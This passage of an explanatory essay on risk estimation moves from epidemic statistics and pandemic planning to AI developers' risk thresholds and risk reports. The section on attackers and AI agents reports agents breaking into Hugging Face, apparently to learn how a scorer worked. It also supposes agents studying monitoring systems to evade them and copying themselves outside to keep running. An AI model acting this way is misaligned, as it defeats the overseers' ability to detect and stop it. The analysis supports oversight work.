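Viruses evolve, but they do not study a country's defences before choosing where to spread. A long record can therefore say more about epidemics than about terrorists. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a worldwide record going back to 1600. To compare epidemics from different centuries, they calculated an intensity for each:

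intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

They then estimated how often epidemics began and what share of them exceeded each level of intensity. Multiplying the two gives the yearly rate of epidemics above that level. The number of epidemics varied greatly over the centuries, but their intensities fitted a single heavy-tailed distribution. Among the worst epidemics, the share above intensity *i* falls roughly in proportion to i^−0.71, so raising the threshold tenfold makes epidemics above it only about five times as rare.

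Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at about 2%. The chance of one like the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% a year, depending on the period. They warned that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases. The chance of at least one pandemic like Covid-19 in 25 years is about 40% if the yearly chance stays at 2%, and about 79% if it is three times as high, at 6%.

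A different method gave a similar answer. The Center for Global Development reported in 2021 that Metabiota, a company that simulated epidemics much as other firms simulate storms, estimated a 2.5% to 3.3% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19. The agreement is encouraging, although both methods draw on some of the same history.

The two main assumptions of the historical method are that old records give a fair picture of how many people died, including in places where few people kept records, and that the pattern of severity stayed the same while medicine, cities and travel changed.

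Even for a recent pandemic, the estimated frequency depends on the choice of death count. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.4 million. With a tail of this shape, using the higher count to define "a pandemic like Covid-19" would roughly halve its estimated frequency.

The method becomes much less reliable beyond the range of the data. When Duke University announced the study, it also said that a pandemic capable of killing everyone was statistically likely within 12,000 years. That estimate requires extending the curve far past any recorded epidemic, since even the 1918 influenza killed only a few per cent of humanity. The curve does not show whether a disease could reach every isolated community or kill everyone it infected.

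### Scoring influenza viruses

Vaccine makers can't use the long-run frequency of outbreaks to choose which virus to work on. For influenza, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, in which experts score an animal virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. These include how well it binds to human cells, whether it spreads between laboratory animals, how many people have caught it, and how much immunity people already have.

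The CDC combines the scores into one result for the virus's potential to start spreading easily between people and another for the harm it would do if that happened. Human infections count most towards the first, and severity of disease counts most towards the second. In each result, the element with the most weight makes up about 29% of the total and the one with the least makes up 1%.

An H7N9 bird flu virus from 2017 scored 6.5 for emergence and 7.5 for harm. An H5N1 virus from a Texas dairy worker in 2024 scored 5.79 and 6.12. These scores help officials decide which viruses to monitor more closely or develop trial vaccines against. They are not probabilities, so a virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3, and the CDC says the tool cannot predict the next pandemic.

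Experts also cannot score a virus until somebody has found it. The virus that caused the 2009 influenza pandemic came from pigs, and nobody had identified it before it infected people.

### Preparing for an unknown disease

In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research, to represent a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. Researchers cannot make a vaccine for an unknown virus in advance, but they can study its relatives and develop methods that can be adapted quickly.

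Work on coronaviruses shows how this can help. Before 2020, researchers studying the MERS coronavirus had worked out how to stabilise the protein that such viruses use to enter cells. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, American researchers used the same technique to design a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. They were fortunate that the new virus had a well-studied relative. In 2024 the WHO's advisers extended the approach to whole families of viruses and bacteria, using well-studied members as prototypes for the rest.

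### How the UK prepared for influenza

British planners had thought hard about pandemics before Covid-19. The government's 2017 National Risk Register contained two relevant scenarios. An influenza pandemic might make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people. A new infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

Covid-19 was a new infectious disease that killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The planners had imagined an even larger disaster, but only from one kind of disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

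The choice of influenza affected the government's preparations. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so planners concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths. They gave little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. South Korea, by contrast, had expanded its testing and tracing after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, and could use both early in 2020.

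Hallett's report criticised the reliance on a single scenario and recommended that the government assess a wider range. A longer list would help only if the scenarios required different responses, so a list of five influenza pandemics of increasing severity would have left the same gap.

### The vaccination campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. He had caught a swine virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested that it had infected about 200 others at the base. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the government responsible for claims.

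More than 40 million people received the vaccine from October. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. There was about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies at least 400 in total. Officials stopped the campaign in December.

The officials may have been right to worry, even though no pandemic came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg's review of the decision for the government, reported that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2% to 20%. Even 2% was serious if the result might resemble 1918. But nobody made the experts state those numbers at the time, and officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. They could have stockpiled it and waited for a second outbreak. They did not wait because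 influenza might spread faster than they could distribute the doses. That concern was plausible, but they had no plan to reconsider as months passed without another case.

### Attackers, outbreaks and AI agents

An AI agent can behave more like Brown and Cox's attacker than like a virus. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how a scorer worked, and an agent that can study a scorer might also study a monitoring system. In the invented event tree, the 30% chance that monitoring misses an intruder may therefore rise once agents have had time to explore the monitoring system. The developer should measure that chance again after each new model and keep the details of its monitoring out of the agents' reach. Repeated measurement is less urgent for accidents, such as an agent deleting a database because it misread an instruction.

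The historical method of Marani and colleagues has no equivalent for AI yet, because it drew on four centuries of epidemics and capable agents have existed for only a few years and change every few months. Scoring is easier to adapt. A developer could rate each new model separately for how easily it might cause a break-in and how much damage would follow, to help decide which models to investigate first. The developer would have less basis for choosing the weights than influenza experts, who can compare their choices with several past pandemics.

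As with Disease X, developers can prepare responses that do not depend on the cause. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only about a week after the attack ended. A quick way to identify whose agent is inside a system and cancel all of that agent's logins would help whether the agent had escaped from a test, followed a criminal's orders or misunderstood its task. But an agent that had copied itself to outside computers could keep running after its logins stopped working, so the developer should rehearse at least one scenario in which its usual response fails.

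## Acting on an uncertain estimate

The developer in the invented case has two estimates of how often its agents will cause a billion-dollar break-in: 0.0012 times a year if its safeguards fail independently, and 0.038 if they share a software flaw. Before anyone knows which is right, it must decide whether to keep running the agents and whether to buy another safeguard. Several rules can turn an estimate into a decision, and they differ in how much the developer has to know. (All figures for this case are still invented.)

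### Limits on probability

A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. Suppose the developer's board accepts at most one billion-dollar loss a century, or 0.01 a year. The first estimate is far below that limit and the second is nearly four times the limit, so the board can't use the limit alone to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

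Regulators in other industries have used risk thresholds for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews several. In American aviation, each type of failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a plane had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that tenth among them.

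A limit therefore means little unless it specifies which risks it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. If the developer applied its limit of 0.01 to each route to a break-in separately, ten routes at 0.009 each would all pass, although together they would cause a disaster about once every 11 years.

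For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often draw the limit as a line on an **F/N diagram**, a graph of frequency against deaths. For example, a line might allow accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with at least 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. A regulator who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each would make the line steeper.

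Limits on acceptable risk vary widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. An AI developer copying a limit from another industry could therefore find one to support almost any conclusion.

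Many regulators set two limits on risk. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics complain that this duty to make risk **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) is vague.

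### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a new safeguard would cost $5 million a year and halve the risk of a $1 billion loss. Its yearly benefit depends on the estimate:

- 0.5 × 0.0012 × $1 billion = $0.6 million
- 0.5 × 0.038 × $1 billion = $19 million

The safeguard saves about an eighth of its cost at the first estimate and almost four times its cost at the second. It breaks even at a rate of 0.01 a year, which in this case is also the board's limit.

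A developer that can say how plausible each estimate is can combine them. With a 10% chance of the shared flaw, the combined rate was about 0.0049, so the safeguard would save $2.4 million and the developer should not buy it. To find the chance q at which it should, the developer solves

0.0012 × (1 − q) + 0.038 × q = 0.01

which gives a q of about 0.24. The managers therefore don't have to agree on the exact chance of a shared flaw, only on whether it is above or below 24%.

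The British duty could lead to the opposite decision at the same estimate of 0.0049. If the risk fell between the two limits, the developer would have to buy the safeguard unless it could show that the $5 million price was grossly disproportionate to the $2.4 million benefit. A price of about twice the benefit probably isn't grossly disproportionate, so the developer would probably have to buy it.

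The answer also depends on whose losses count. The victim is another company, and if the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard would save the developer $1.9 million a year even at the higher estimate. The developer would then reject a safeguard that would save $19 million a year in total. This is a good reason for regulators to set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate choice.

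### When nobody can say which estimate is right

The managers may be unable to agree even on whether the chance of a flaw is above 24%. The next table adds a third choice, replacing the shared software for $3 million a year, and shows the expected yearly cost of each choice, including the price of the measure.

| Choice | If the rate is 0.0012 | If the rate is 0.038 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.2 million | $38 million |
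| Add the safeguard | $5.6 million | $24 million |
| Replace the shared software | $4.2 million | $3.2 million |

**Minimising the worst outcome** requires a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities. Applied literally, this rule leads to the strange conclusion that the safeguard isn't worth buying. The safeguard halves the chance of a break-in but doesn't make one impossible, so the worst outcome with it is a $1 billion loss plus its $5 million price, compared with $1 billion without it. The rule would also favour paying $100 million a year for offline backups that capped the damage at $50 million, even if the chance of a break-in was one in a billion.

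A milder version compares the worst expected costs. At worst, the expected cost of doing nothing is $38 million a year and that of adding the safeguard is $24 million, so the safeguard is better. Brown and Cox used this version when they split the protection between two cities. It requires a range of probabilities but no view about which is right. Whoever chooses the range has a lot of influence, because one extreme estimate may decide the answer.

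In **robust decision-making**, analysts look for an option that performs acceptably across the whole range. They test each option under many combinations of assumptions, find where it does badly, and use those failures to design a better one. If the managers will accept any expected cost below $10 million a year, only replacing the software qualifies. At the lower estimate, it costs just $3 million more than doing nothing. However, an option is robust only against the possibilities that analysts have tested, and the new software might have a flaw of its own.

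### Finding the measurement that would settle the choice

Suppose that replacing the software would take a year, so for now the developer can only add the safeguard or do nothing. To choose, the developer only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.01. For the risk to be that high, the lower estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 8.3. This table shows how far off each input would have to be to cause an error that large by itself.

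| Input | Current estimate | Value needed to reach 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entries per year | 4 | 33 |
| Monitoring misses the agent | 0.3 | None (even 1 gives only 0.004) |
| The company's defences fail | 0.2 | None (even 1 gives only 0.006) |
| The agent reaches a critical system | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Finding out whether the safeguards fail together could change the decision. Measuring more precisely how often the monitoring works could not do so by itself, because the risk would be below the limit even if the monitoring never worked.

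The developer could run drills in which a test agent has to get past every safeguard in turn. Of 20 agents that beat both the monitoring and the company's defences, an average of two (10%) will reach a critical system if failures are independent, compared with about seven (36%) if the shared flaw exists. The drills must start at the beginning, because agents placed directly inside the network would mostly be tested on days without the flaw. They must also run throughout the year, since the flaw is present only a tenth of the time. Getting 20 agents that far could take more than 300 drills, so the developer should first ask both security teams which software they use.

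The developer can also calculate the most a test for the flaw is worth. With a 10% chance of the flaw, the developer would do nothing, at an expected cost of $4.9 million a year. A perfect test would let it buy the safeguard only if the flaw existed, lowering the expected cost to $3.5 million. A perfect test is therefore worth up to $1.4 million for each year the choice lasts, and an imperfect one is worth less.

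### Why AI developers set limits on capabilities

AI developers mostly use **capability thresholds**, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates.

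The main reason, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that developers can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risk. The knowledge needed for a risk estimate is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. But a company that considers only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, may set the threshold too strictly. It may also accept far more risk from one kind of capability than from another without noticing.

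Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that companies:

1. define risk thresholds;
2. use them to help set capability thresholds;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

For the developer in the invented case, the first step is the limit of 0.01. The second requires a model of how the harm could come about, such as the event tree. If a new agent were better at every stage by the same factor, a 1.7-fold rise in each of the four probabilities would take the risk from 0.0012 to 0.01, because 1.7⁴ is about 8.3. The developer could therefore set its capability threshold at evading monitoring in 51% of drills, compared with 30% now. It should set the threshold lower if it suspects a shared flaw, since the risk would then already be too high.

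Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates improve. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of automatically stopping a release. This is sensible when estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, but a company could use that uncertainty to explain away every unwelcome result.

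### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Companies can respond to a crossed threshold by adding safeguards and continuing. OpenAI announced its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to another model rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

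The safeguards can require a lot of computing power. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the monitoring reduces the risk, which a capability rating doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection, including closed test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. One flaw might defeat several of them, as in the developer's higher estimate.

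Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

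The argument about competitors has some force, but every developer can use it. If ten developers each create the same small risk, any of them can truthfully say that about nine-tenths of the total risk would remain if it stopped. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring its reports to state the absolute risk as well. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

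Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The current version of that threshold includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold seems to have been crossed already. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had not found any current model to be over the threshold but might reach it soon. METR's range includes values above and below the threshold,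 much as the developer's two estimates fall on either side of 0.01.

### What "low" means in a company's risk report

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate, but none of the policy's thresholds specifies an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

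The reports express many of their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised a rating from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It is encouraging that Anthropic changed the rating in response to evidence, but readers can't tell from the words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

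Describing probabilities in words causes more difficulty when an argument has several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.3%. Another takes them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves about 2.3%. The two readers would disagree about whether the risk is below a 1% limit, even though both accept everything in the report. Companies could avoid this by stating a range for each phrase, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%.

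### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

People can use a comparison of expected losses to support almost anything if the possible loss is large enough, as with Gowers's figure of eight million lives.

Ignoring probabilities below some minimum is an unreliable remedy because people can make any risk look small by dividing it up. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested a minimum of 1 in 10,000. A rate of 0.0012 a year is about 1 in 300,000 a day, so the developer could ignore the risk each day, even though it adds up to a 1.2% chance over ten years.

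A series of reasonable choices can also lead to an unreasonable one. Most people would rather face a 10% chance of some loss than a 9% chance of a loss 100 times as large. They might make the same choice again when the probability falls by another tenth and the loss grows another hundredfold. After 200 such steps, the probability is below one in ten billion, yet someone who made the same choice every time must consider that risk worse than the original 10% one. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must identify the step at which avoiding a loss 100 times larger stopped being worth a slightly higher chance of the smaller one.

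The series ends sooner if losses have a ceiling, as they do for a $1 billion break-in or a disaster that kills everyone now alive. Losses have almost no ceiling for someone who also counts every person who might live in the future, so the objection is strongest against arguments about human extinction. It has little force against the developer's estimates, which aren't tiny. Even at the higher estimate, preventing the break-in completely would be worth at most $38 million a year.

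When the probability that a precaution will prevent a catastrophe is tiny, an assessor should ask whether it could also make one more likely. A new monitoring system might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it might give an attacker another way into the system. If no evidence shows which is more likely, multiplying only the chance of prevention by a vast loss is misleading. This is not a reason to ignore small risks with a known mechanism, such as asteroid impacts.

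### Whether publishing a number does harm

A company that can proceed only if its risk estimate is below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and a biased estimate can be hard to spot. For example, if five inputs multiply to a risk of 0.02, lowering each by 13% brings the result down to about 0.01, and no single change would look suspicious.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and suggest involving outside assessors, or giving each step to a different assessor so that nobody can adjust the total. They also point out that setting a limit in advance prevents a company from seeing its estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. Keeping the number private would not remove the temptation to adjust either the estimate or the limit, and a word such as "low" is even easier to manipulate than a number.

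A published assessment can also reassure people when it shouldn't. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Anyone reassured by that verdict had relied on protection that was partly missing. But the policy requires each report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one, so readers have a way to learn of such mistakes.

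Outside review helps more when the reviewers can check the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A company with that right could publish only the reviews it liked, so readers need to know who could have stopped publication as well as what the reviewers concluded. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.
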